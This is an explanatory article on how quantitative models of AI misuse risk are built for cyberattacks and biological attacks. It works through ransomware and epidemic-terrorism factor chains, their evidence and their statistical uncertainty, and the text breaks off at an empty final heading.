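# How Models of AI Misuse Risk Differ Between Cyberattacks and Biological Attacks

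## What a factor chain is and how each domain fills it in

Models of AI misuse risk estimate how much harm people could do with the help of AI and how often they would do it. Researchers have built such models for cyberattacks, in which someone breaks into, disables or steals from computer systems, and for biological attacks, in which someone deliberately releases a disease-causing organism or a toxin. Criminals attack computer systems every day, and police forces, government agencies and security firms keep some record of these attacks. Biological attacks are very rare, but one that started an epidemic could kill millions of people.

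To build a factor chain, modellers split the path from a would-be attacker to the final damage into stages, put a number on each stage and multiply the numbers together. Factor chains for cyberattacks and biological attacks have much the same structure, but the evidence behind the numbers differs greatly.

### From test scores to harm

Companies that build the most capable AI systems usually choose a dangerous capability, test their systems for it, and add safeguards if the results cross a threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that this process does not measure the risk itself. A company therefore cannot tell how far a safeguard lowers the risk or whether it is enough.

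Cybench, a test that Murray and colleagues use, consists of 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions. A high score means that an AI system can find and exploit flaws in a practice setting. Harm also depends on how many criminal groups would use the system, how well a real company defends its network, and whether a victim would pay a ransom, which the score does not measure.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) describes the same problem in biology. Suppose a trial shows that an AI system enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to produce an influenza virus in a laboratory. The trial alone would not show how much more likely a major epidemic becomes. To work that out, someone would also have to estimate how many such graduates there are, what fraction would want to start an epidemic, how many would get past the police and other obstacles,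 and whether the virus would spread. A factor chain includes a number for each of these quantities, so that researchers can use a test result to update one number and then recalculate the total.

### The general formula

In its simplest form the chain has four factors:

**expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × success probability × severity**

An actor is a person or group that carries out the kind of attack being modeled. An attempt is an effort that meets some stated minimum, and the attempt rate is the number of attempts per actor per year. Success probability is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Severity is the damage from one successful attack, in money or in deaths. Multiplying the number of actors, attempt rate, success probability and severity gives harm per year.

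Expected harm is an average weighted by probability, so very different situations can have the same expected harm. A hundred attacks a year that cost $1 million each have an expected harm of $100 million a year. So does a $100 billion disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year. An observer could check the estimate for the attacks within a year. Ten years of watching for the disaster would most likely turn up nothing, whether the estimate was right or ten times too high.

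The baseline is the risk without the AI capability in question. AI uplift is the change in one factor, or in the whole product, that results from attackers having access to an AI system. Because the factors are multiplied together, their uplifts multiply too. If AI raised both the number of attempts and the probability of success by 50%, expected harm would rise to 2.25 times the baseline.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps gives the probability of overall success only if each one assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier steps. An attacker who already holds an administrator's password will find the next step easier than one who does not, so a probability that ignored this would be too low. Murray and colleagues therefore ask for each step's probability given success in the step before it.

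The larger factors raise a related difficulty. For any two uncertain quantities *X* and *Y*, the average of the product is

**E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)**

where the last term, the covariance, measures how far the two rise and fall together. Multiplying the averages gives the right answer only when that term is zero. It may well not be zero for crime. An attack that pays well attracts more attackers, so attempts and severity can rise together, and a simple product then understates the harm. Defenders who lose a lot of money spend more on protection, which pushes the other way.

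### Two published chains

The cyber models come from SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general procedure, which is to choose scenarios, estimate a baseline for each factor, and then estimate how each factor would change as AI systems reach given scores on a test. Murray and colleagues apply it to nine scenarios, published in December 2025. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They range from phishing by amateurs, through ransomware against small and large companies, to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by the most capable states. All nine use the four factors of the general formula and express harm in dollars a year. This is a simplification, since an attack on a hospital or a power grid can also injure people.

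Within each scenario, Murray and colleagues break the probability of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They assume that the attacker must complete every step and that each step either fully succeeds or fails. They connect the parts of the model in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using the same tool to decide when a cyber risk has become too high.

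Righetti's biological model, from the research organisation GovAI, covers a single scenario, in which an individual or a group of at most five people causes an epidemic without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. Righetti defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people. The scenario therefore excludes state weapons programmes, larger groups such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, and agents such as anthrax that do not pass readily from person to person. Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems of a given ability.

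The chain has six factors:

- **Number of actors:** people with the relevant education and enough money to buy the equipment.
- **Laboratory success:** the share of them who could produce a known virus if they had the equipment and nobody interfered.
- **Operational success:** the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles that a laboratory trial leaves out, including detection.
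- **Radicalization:** the probability, per year, that such a person actually sets out to make a virus as a weapon, with at least a month of effort as the rough minimum.
- **Escalation:** the probability that a released virus causes an epidemic.
- **Deaths:** the number of people an epidemic would kill.

Righetti makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, and everyone else, then adds the three groups together. With *g* standing for the group, the calculation is

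**expected deaths per year = Σ(A_g × L_g × O_g × R_g) × E × D**

where the letters are the initials of the six factors in the order above.

These six factors fit the general formula with some rearrangement. The number of actors times the radicalization rate replaces actors times attempts. Laboratory success, operational success and escalation together make up the success probability, and deaths are the severity. The two chains start from different groups of people. Murray and colleagues start from criminal groups that already attack companies, so a cyber model can leave out motive. Righetti starts from millions of people who have done nothing wrong, so the biological model has to include motive as a separate factor by estimating the very small share who would ever try an attack.

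The two baselines also assume different conditions. In the SaferAI models' baseline, attackers have either no AI or AI too weak to solve even the easiest of the chosen test tasks, and most of the figures come from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. Righetti's baseline is the difficulty of an attack in 2025, which he compares with future scenarios in which AI systems cross stated thresholds.

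### A cyber baseline, multiplied out

Murray and colleagues work through one scenario in full, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The attacker is a criminal group of about ten people with about $1 million in resources. The group is an "affiliate", meaning that it rents its ransomware from a larger criminal operation and shares the proceeds. The victim has 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The group steals the company's data, encrypts its systems and demands payment to unlock the systems and keep the data private.

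| Factor | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors (groups) | 10 | 1 to 40 | The known size of one ransomware operation, then a series of assumed or surveyed shares |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | An estimate of working time, weighed against past successes |
| Success probability | 6.4% | A separate range for each step | Judgments about nine steps, with some support from industry data |
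| Severity | about $0.8 million | Ransom $50,000 to $400,000; recovery $0.3 million to $1.5 million | Industry surveys and data on ransom payments |

Murray and colleagues start their count of actors with LockBit, a ransomware operation that had 193 affiliates at its height. They assume similar numbers for the other large operations and fewer for the rest, which gives 700 affiliates in all. About 200 of these are groups of ten. Of those 200, 40 percent attack companies of the right size, 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29 percent of those get in by the method that the scenario specifies, which leaves about ten groups. Some of these percentages come from surveys and others are assumptions. Published figures for the share that both steals and encrypts data vary widely, and Murray and colleagues chose the one that fitted their definition most directly.

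They estimate the attempt rate in three ways. A ten-person group has enough working time for about 150 attacks a year. Records of successful attacks suggest about 350, assuming one attack in ten succeeds. A group that wanted one paid ransom a month to keep its members motivated would need about 400. They settle on 200, giving the most weight to the estimate from working time.

The number of attempts depends heavily on what counts as one. Murray and colleagues count only attacks on a particular system that the attackers have already found to be vulnerable. By contrast, one published figure for ransomware attempts in 2022 is 493 million. If some 3,000 criminals made them, each made about 160,000 that year. That count probably includes every automated scan or phishing email, so multiplying it by a 6.4 percent success probability would give an absurd result.

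The success probability is a product in its own right. Murray and colleagues put preparation at 100 percent, because the victim can do nothing to prevent it. Nine steps remain, from getting into the network (60 percent) and running malicious code (50 percent) to encrypting the files (80 percent):

**0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064**

No single step is very hard for this group, and yet about 94 attempts in 100 fail.

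Severity has two parts. Around 30 percent of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000, so the average ransom across all successful attacks is $165,000. Recovery, including lost business, costs about $650,000. Together they come to $815,000, which Murray and colleagues round to $0.8 million. The full chain is then:

**10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year**

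Ten groups make 2,000 attempts a year, 128 of which succeed, and each success costs the victim and its insurers about $0.8 million.

This total is the product of each factor's most likely value, which differs from the average when the range is lopsided. The number of groups, for example, could be as low as 1 or as high as 40, with 10 as the best guess, so the average lies above 10. For this reason Murray and colleagues also run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for every factor from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. The resulting totals vary widely. With 1 group instead of 10, the product falls to about $10 million, and with 40 it rises to about $410 million. Setting every factor to its lower bound gives about $29,000 a year, and setting every factor to its upper bound gives about $16 billion. Either combination is far less likely than a single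 factor reaching its bound, but the gap between them shows how quickly moderate uncertainty builds up along a chain.

The example also shows why a test score is a poor guide to harm. How much a new ability adds to expected harm depends on how often the attacker fails without it. Collecting files already works 90 percent of the time, so an AI system that made the attacker perfect at it would raise expected harm by at most 11 percent. Making the attacker perfect at running malicious code, which works half the time, would double expected harm.

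Murray and colleagues can also compare this baseline with recorded payments, a check that is much harder to make for a biological baseline. The chain implies that the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people who work as affiliates earned at the same rate, the worldwide total would be $600 million. Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The check is loose, because ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage and the figure of 3,000 people rests on the same assumptions as the count of groups. It is still useful, because it would have revealed an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

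### Four kinds of evidence

Modellers can set a factor's value in four ways. A direct count takes the number from records, such as those of known victims or university degrees. An experiment measures it under controlled conditions. For instance, an uplift trial compares people who work on a task with an AI system to people who work on it without one. A reference class is a set of past events similar enough to the one in question that modellers can apply their rate to it. Where these methods leave gaps, modellers use expert judgment, ideally through expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which experts give numerical estimates with ranges.

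Estimates of most factors draw on more than one of these. To judge how long a would-be bioterrorist would persist before giving up, Righetti used bomb plots as a reference class, looked at dieting and gym membership as a rough check, and surveyed 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Experiments have the narrowest scope of the four, since a trial can measure whether novices complete a laboratory procedure but not how many people want to start an epidemic.

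Righetti grades the evidence for each factor in the biological chain:

| Factor | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | High | Direct data and other indirect measures exist |
| Laboratory success | Low | Experts disagree; uplift trials may help |
| Operational success | Medium | No direct data; uplift trials may help |
| Radicalization | Low | Experts disagree; security agencies may hold private data |
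| Escalation | Low | No public estimates, though it is possible to rule out extreme values |
| Deaths | High | No direct information, but a large literature on natural pandemics |

Only the first and last factors in the chain are graded high, and neither grade rests on evidence about attacks. The number of actors comes largely from education and wealth statistics, which count people who could in principle afford an attempt. The estimate of deaths uses natural pandemics as a reference class because no deliberate release by a small group has ever caused an epidemic. The high grades therefore reflect how much relevant material exists, not how closely it matches an attack. The factors in between, which cover what an attacker would do and whether it would work, are graded medium or low.

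The cyber chain has no such table, and its evidence is weaker than the volume of cybercrime might suggest. Murray and colleagues say that attackers publish little about themselves and mostly mention their successes, that victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and that companies can report only the attacks they notice. Few sources give success rates for individual steps by type of attacker and defender. Even estimates of the average ransom payment differ. Across companies of all sizes, Murray and colleagues derive an average from one industry survey that is about four times the figure from Coveware, a firm that handles ransomware cases.

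Cybercrime does leave a count of successes and losses, which constrains the chain's result even where single factors are weak. If a modeller estimates attempts by dividing known successes by an assumed success probability, an error in that probability cancels when the two factors are multiplied again. The modeller can therefore be badly wrong about how often attacks fail and still be roughly right about the damage. Murray and colleagues relied on this only in part, since they gave more weight to working time than to past successes, but the records were available. In the biological chain the count of successes is zero, which is compatible with a wide range of low rates.

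Part of this contrast comes from the choice of scenarios. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks with a long history because such attacks matter and there are data on them. Righetti chose epidemics because they could be catastrophic, and lone attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. The evidence on a common crime would differ from the evidence on an unprecedented disaster even within one domain. Cyberattacks can also cause rare disasters, for example through worms, which are programs that spread themselves. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* breaks this risk down into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. The quality of evidence in a model of worms should resemble that in the ransomware model if the domain is what matters, or that in the model of epidemics if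 the event's frequency is.

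## How many attacks are attempted

The number of attacks attempted in a year is the number of actors times the attempt rate. For cyberattacks, researchers have counts of attacks from victims' complaints and surveys, but no count of the attackers. For biological attacks, governments publish the number of people who earn the relevant degrees, but the share of them who would ever try to start an epidemic is an informed guess.

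### Counting cyberattacks

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints about online crime in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Ten years earlier it received 288,000, according to ASIS's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*.

Very few of these complaints describe the kind of attack in the ransomware model. About 453,000 concern fraud. The most common types are extortion, investment schemes and phishing, in which a criminal's message tricks the recipient into giving away a password or money. Security Point Break (2026) reports just over 3,600 ransomware complaints, or 0.4 percent of the total. Ransomware makes up 39 percent of a group that also covers data breaches, malware, botnets and the hijacking of phone numbers, so the whole group is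 roughly 9,000 complaints. A modeller who treated all of the roughly one million complaints as break-ins would overestimate the number of break-ins by a factor of about a hundred.

The British government's science and technology department, DSIT, regularly surveys organisations about attacks instead of waiting for them to complain. Interviews for the latest edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), took place between August and December 2025. Some 43 percent of businesses, or about 612,000, reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, as did 28 percent of charities, according to Solicitors Journal's *Cyber security breaches affecting UK businesses*. Computer Weekly gives the share of businesses by type of attack: 38 percent for phishing, 12 percent for impersonation and 1 percent for ransomware. These shares include any business that had at least one such attack,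 so a company that noticed one phishing email counts the same as a company that noticed a thousand.

Comparing the British and American figures gives a rough idea of how many victims don't report attacks. If 612,000 businesses are 43 percent of the total, Britain has about 1.4 million businesses, and 1 percent of them is about 14,000. Because the 1 percent is rounded, it could represent anything from 7,000 to 21,000 businesses. Even 7,000 is almost twice the number of ransomware complaints that the FBI received in a year, and the American economy is many times larger than the British one. Some British respondents may have counted attacks that they stopped, and the estimate rests on a small number of affected firms. But it is hard to explain a gap of this size unless most American victims never went to the FBI.

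Surveys also miss attacks that victims never detect, such as the copying of a customer database by a thief who leaves no trace. Under-reporting also makes trends hard to interpret. Complaints to the FBI more than tripled in ten years, which could have happened because crime increased, because more victims learned where to complain, or both.

The choice of what to call an attempt changes the count even more. Suppose that a criminal sends 10,000 phishing emails, gets into five companies' networks and extracts a ransom from one of them. That is 10,000 attempts if each email counts, and five if only break-ins count. Either number is usable as long as the success probability has the same definition:

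**10,000 emails × 1/10,000 = 1 success**

**5 break-ins × 1/5 = 1 success**

Multiplying the number of emails from one source by the success rate of break-ins from another would give 2,000 successes. Published counts rarely come with a success probability based on the same definition of an attempt, so even a million records may not give a modeller enough data.

### Guessing at the attackers

GovAI's study of computer worms estimates how many attackers exist at each level of ability. It sorts attackers by the most demanding operation they could carry out, using a scale from the research organisation RAND.

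| Attackers | What their largest operations involve | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | About 1 million |
| Individual professional hackers | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | 100 to 1,000 |
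| Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 10 to 50 |
| The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | About 5 |

The numbers come from a small survey, and GovAI describes them as uncertain. The first round had 21 respondents (13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts), and the second had 17, including four experts. The organisers recruited experts who were easy to reach, so the experts' views may not be typical of the field. For the middle levels, the top of each range is five or ten times the bottom.

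Murray and colleagues estimated that there are about 200 ransomware groups with ten members each, which falls within the range of 100 to 1,000 for groups of that size. This is weak support for the range, because their estimate covers only ransomware and depends on several assumed shares.

An attempt rate per actor also means something different in the table's top and bottom rows. A hobbyist is one person, but GovAI treats a whole state as a single actor even if it has many hacking teams, so one state could run more operations in a year than a thousand hobbyists.

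Uncertainty about the number of attackers can matter a great deal even in a model that has no such factor. In the worm model, each level of attacker has a single "willingness" value, which is the probability that at least one member would launch a worm if able to. If each of *N* members would do so with probability *q*, and they decide independently, that value is

**P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)^N**

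If *q* is 1 in 100,000, the probability that at least one professional hacker is willing is about 10 percent with 10,000 hackers and about 63 percent with 100,000. Both numbers of hackers are within the survey's range, and a respondent who gives a single willingness value has to assume one of them, perhaps without noticing. GovAI acknowledges that a separate factor for the number of actors might have been better.

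Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change each factor in one cyberattack scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The estimates varied much more for the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

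A poor estimate of the number of attackers may not matter much for the baseline of a common crime. If a modeller knows there were 2,000 attempts, the total is the same whether ten groups made 200 each or 20 groups made 100 each. The split matters once something changes only the number of attackers or only the number of attempts each one makes, for example if AI brings in new attackers without making existing ones attack more often.

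Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that work on AI misuse often leaves its assumptions about attackers unstated or without evidence. Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The levels in the worm study combine most of these, so a more skilled attacker always has more people and a larger budget. A highly skilled hacker with no money does not clearly fit any level. Righetti's biological model uses only two of the six attributes, knowledge and money, and measures knowledge by education, which makes it possible to count people from public statistics.

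### Counting people who could attempt a biological attack

Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and can afford the equipment. About 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering can also afford it, as can about 200 million others.

The estimate for doctorates begins with American records, which show about 2,600 relevant degrees a year. People of working age graduated over a span of about 45 years, but universities awarded fewer doctorates in the earlier years, and some older graduates' skills are out of date. Righetti therefore treats the 45 years as equal to 16 years at the present rate. He assumes that 60 percent of these people could afford the equipment and that there are 3.5 times as many in the world as in the United States:

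**2,600 × 16 × 0.6 × 3.5 ≈ 87,000**

He rounded this to 100,000, then raised it to 150,000 after comparing it with unpublished work by a biosecurity consulting firm, which used other data such as the number of journal articles in each country. The range is 40,000 to 400,000. For the two larger groups, the top of the range is four times the bottom.

These estimates are good by the standards of the field, but they still depend on how an expert is defined. The biologist Kevin Esvelt estimated that the United States gains a little over 500 new experts a year, while Righetti's more detailed calculation gave roughly 3,000. Righetti explains that he used a broader definition than Esvelt, who counted people who already have all the necessary skills, and assumed a lower probability of laboratory success to account for the difference. As with phishing emails and break-ins, a broader definition doesn't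 distort the overall estimate if the next factor is reduced to match.

### The share who would try

Almost none of these people would ever want to start an epidemic. Righetti sets a separate radicalization rate for each group, which is the probability that a person in that group makes a serious attempt in a given year. Multiplying this rate by the size of the group gives the expected number of attempts per year.

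| Group | People | Rate per million people a year | Range | Implied attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.03 to 3 | 0.045 |
| Bachelor's degrees in science and engineering | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.003 to 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.3 | 2 |

The experts Righetti interviewed mostly agreed that the motive is exceptionally rare, but disagreed about how rare. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and a bomb or an assassination gets it much more easily. An infectious disease would also kill the attacker's own side. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. However, a few groups and ideologies do favour mass death, including doomsday cults and some strands of radical environmentalism. A person acting alone may have no side to protect, and the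 novelty of the method could also attract attackers.

Such arguments do not give a number, so Righetti looked for reference classes. The rates in the table below are calculated from the counts and populations in his appendix. A person-year is one person living through one year.

| Reference class | Events | Rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|
| People pursuing biological agents other than toxins, 1993–2024 | 13, about half by science graduates | 0.01 |
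| Organisations that might have chosen an epidemic agent, 1970–2024 | About 2.5, after weighting doubtful cases | 0.002 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War | 32 | 0.002 |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Public mass shootings in the US, 1976–2018 | 158 | 0.015 |

The first two rows come closest to the event in question, but they match it poorly. For the second row, the researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed past cases and judged whether the people involved would have pursued an epidemic agent if the technology had existed. She found six possible cases, including al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, which is too large a group for Righetti's scenario.

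The other rows cover different crimes and serve as limits. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than pilot murder-suicides or mass shootings. He is less sure about plots to assassinate a sitting president. They may be more common than attempts to start an epidemic, but they also have a very specific aim, and he takes their rate as reasonably close to his best guess.

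Righetti also made an estimate based on people's beliefs. He estimates that about 450,000 people in the United States hold views whose most extreme version could justify an epidemic, based on the relative sizes of online communities. To estimate how many would act on such views, he looked at better-documented movements. For example, about 450,000 Americans on the far right think political murder is justified, and there are about 20 far-right attacks and plots a year, or one for every 22,000 of these people. If only killings count, the rate is one for every 650,000, so the definition of an attempt again changes the result by a factor of 30. He then assumes that 10 to 50 percent of violent attempts by people in the first group would aim at an epidemic. His median estimate is one attempt in the United States every ten years, or about 0.0005 per million people a year. He thinks this is too low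 because it leaves out people who act for no ideological reason.

Finally, typical answers in the survey of experts and superforecasters were far higher, at about 10 per million for people with doctorates and 0.1 per million for non-experts. Two respondents said 1 in 1,000, which would mean 150 serious attempts every year among people with doctorates alone. Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question and treated the survey as an upper limit.

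### An error in the denominator

The main text of Righetti's report gives a rate of assassination plots that is about 40 times too high, while the appendix gets it right. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. The appendix divides the same 32 plots by an adult population that averaged about 175 million. Over nearly 80 years, that population comes to about 14 billion person-years, so there was one plot for every 400 million or so, not 32.

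The rate calculated from past biological plots has a smaller discrepancy. The main text counts two comparable cases in 30 years and expresses this as two per 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million. But 20 million science and engineering graduates over 30 years is 600 million person-years, which gives about 0.003 per million. The true rate is somewhat higher because there were fewer graduates in the 1990s than there are now.

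These errors affect the model's results. The model uses a rate of 0.03 attempts per million person-years for people with bachelor's degrees, which is between the 0.01 that the main text takes from biological plots and the 0.1 it takes from assassinations. With the correct denominator for assassinations, both reference classes give a rate of 0.01 or less. The appendix ends with a best guess of one attempt per billion person-years, or 0.001 per million, and a range from 0.0002 to 0.02 per million. The model's 0.03 is 30 times that best guess and above the top of the range.

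The rate for people with doctorates is harder to test, because none of the reference classes covers them. At 0.3 per million, it is about as high as the rate of murder-suicide among airline pilots. Righetti sets it ten times higher than the rate for people with bachelor's degrees because laboratory biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible, and because people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, was an anthrax researcher. These reasons support a higher rate, but they do not show that it should be ten times higher rather than three or fifty.

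The effect of the error depends on the rate assumed for people with doctorates, and there is very little evidence for choosing that rate. This group accounts for about two-thirds of the yearly probability of an attack in Righetti's baseline, because its members are much more likely to succeed. If their rate stays at 0.3 and the other two rates fall to the appendix's 0.001, the probability drops by about a third. If their rate also falls by a factor of 30, the probability falls by nearly the same factor.

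### What a small count can establish

Even a perfect record of attempts would leave the biological rate uncertain, because chance has a large effect on small counts. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, the probability of seeing *n* of them in *T* years is

**P(n) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^n / n!**

where λ is the true rate per year. This is the Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. For 10,000 incidents the standard deviation is 100, or 1 percent, and a 95 percent range extends about 2 percent either way.

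Two events in 30 years suggest a rate of 0.067 a year, but very different rates could have produced them. If the true rate were 0.008 a year, the expected count over 30 years would be 0.24, and the chance of seeing two or more events would be 2.5 percent. If the true rate were 0.24, the expected count would be 7.2, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be 2.5 percent. The 95 percent range therefore runs from 0.008 to 0.24 a year, or from one attempt in about 120 years to one in about four, a 30-fold difference. A record with no events would be compatible with any rate from zero to about 0.1 a year.

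Some cyber counts are small too. In a survey of 2,000 businesses, 1 percent is 20 businesses, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 31. Computer Weekly reports that ransomware in Britain fell from 3 percent to 1 percent over the past year. In a sample of that size, this fall would be too large to attribute to chance, but a fall from 1.5 percent to 1 percent would not be.

The formula also assumes that attacks are independent, which is false in both domains. One criminal campaign can hit a hundred companies with the same method. If 10,000 incidents came from 100 such campaigns of equal size, the range would be about 20 percent either way instead of 2 percent. Terrorist attacks come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year in the 2010s. About half of the attackers had no connection to a group. A rate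 estimated from a quiet period could be far too low for the following decade, and two events are too few to show whether a period was quiet or busy.

### Attempts that never reach the record

The number of attempts is uncertain partly because of chance and partly because many attempts leave no public trace. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a poison. The United States has had about eight public cases this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the experts he consulted felt strongly that more than ten people a year actually set out to use it, over 30 times as many.

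Statistical error cannot explain that difference. Eight cases in 25 years give a 95 percent range of about 0.14 to 0.63 a year, so if the experts are right, nearly all attempts are missing from the record. Attempts could plausibly go unrecorded for several reasons. Some people give up before anyone notices, the police may prefer not to publicise a plot they have stopped, and state and local authorities in the United States have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they prevent. But the experts' figure is an impression, and they may not have been counting the same thing. Someone who talks about ricin online and someone who spends a month trying to make it are both "interested", but only the second would meet Righetti's minimum for an attempt.

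Under-reporting is easier to measure for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. Researchers can survey companies anonymously or trace ransom payments to estimate roughly what fraction of ransomware attacks goes unreported. A survey would not work for biological plots, because almost nobody has been involved in one and those who have would not admit it. Security agencies may have files on plots they foiled, but outside researchers cannot see them.

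Taken at face value, the biological model's three radicalization rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or about 80 between 1993 and 2024. The database that Righetti used lists 13 cases in those years of anyone pursuing a biological agent other than a toxin, and few of those people were trying to cause an epidemic. It may be that at least five in six attempts went unrecorded, or that the rates are too high. A third possibility is that people who could succeed, the only people to whom the model applies the rates, are much more likely to try than others with the same education. The total number of attempts would then be well below 80, and the rates would describe at most a few hundred thousand capable people, too small a group to measure with any of the reference classes.

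## How often an attempt succeeds

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated for attackers who have completed the earlier ones:

**P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …**

Researchers have little data on failed attempts in either domain. But a cybercriminal typically loses a few days on a failed attack, while a biological attacker can lose months, so cybercriminals can try far more often.

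### Why the steps depend on one another

Righetti made a rough check on his estimates of laboratory success by borrowing an error rate from another skilled job. He took a laboratory procedure with 14 difficult steps and assumed a 3 percent chance of a mistake at each, which is about the rate for surgery:

**0.97^14 ≈ 65%**

He points out that this figure is too low because it treats the steps as independent. A surgeon who has just completed ten operations without a mistake is probably better than average, so the risk of a mistake in the eleventh is below 3 percent.

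The size of this bias depends on how common mistakes are. Suppose half of all people make a mistake in 1 percent of steps and the other half in 5 percent. The average is still 3 percent, but 68 percent of people would complete all 14 steps, close to the original 65 percent. If the steps are much harder, so that half of people succeed at 90 percent of them and the other half at 50 percent, the average success rate per step is 70 percent. Raising that to the 14th power gives a 0.7 percent chance of completing all 14 steps. The correct figure is 11 percent, about 17 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the skilled half.

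The difference arises because each step removes a larger share of the unskilled people than of the skilled ones, so those who remain are more likely to pass the next step. In this example, 70 percent of people pass the first step, 76 percent of those who reach the second pass it, and 88 percent of those who reach the sixth pass it. An expert who estimates the difficulty of a late step has to picture the few attackers who would get that far, not the average beginner.

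Like attackers, victims differ from one another. A company that neglects its software updates may well neglect its backups too, so an attacker who gets in easily is also more likely to succeed in the later stages of the attack.

### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

The ATT&CK catalogue sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or stealing data, and lists the methods for each. Murray and colleagues include a tactic in a scenario only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail.

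The ransomware scenario leaves out three of the 14 steps. It omits keeping long-term access to the victim's computers because ransomware groups now often finish within a day, and stealing passwords because that overlaps with gaining administrator privileges. It also omits evading the victim's defences, because an attacker whose program is blocked by security software has already failed at running it, and a separate step would count the same failure twice. Adding such a step with a 70 percent chance of success would have lowered the overall probability of success from 6.4 to 4.5 percent, although nothing about the attack had changed.

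Two of the remaining 11 tactics are preparation, and the other nine are the steps that multiply to 6.4 percent. The first six of these have the following values:

| Step | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Finding the important systems and data | 85% | 70% to 95% |
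| Spreading to other computers | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 75% to 95% |

The most likely values for these six steps multiply to 10 percent, the lower bounds to 0.3 percent, and the upper bounds to 53 percent. The true values are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges, but several estimates could be wrong in the same direction if the experts have misjudged how well a typical company defends itself.

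Some steps can succeed in more than one way. If an attacker can try two methods that each work half the time, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

**0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%**

If the attacker has time for only one attempt, the chance of success is 50 percent. It is also 50 percent if he can make two attempts but any defence that stops one also stops the other.

Murray and colleagues set the baseline values by combining figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the specialist press. One outside expert then reviewed each model, and the team usually accepted the suggested changes. The scenario assumes that attackers use flaws that are already public. Finding a new flaw would add a much harder step, which may be the main bottleneck for computer worms.

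### What the measured rates measure

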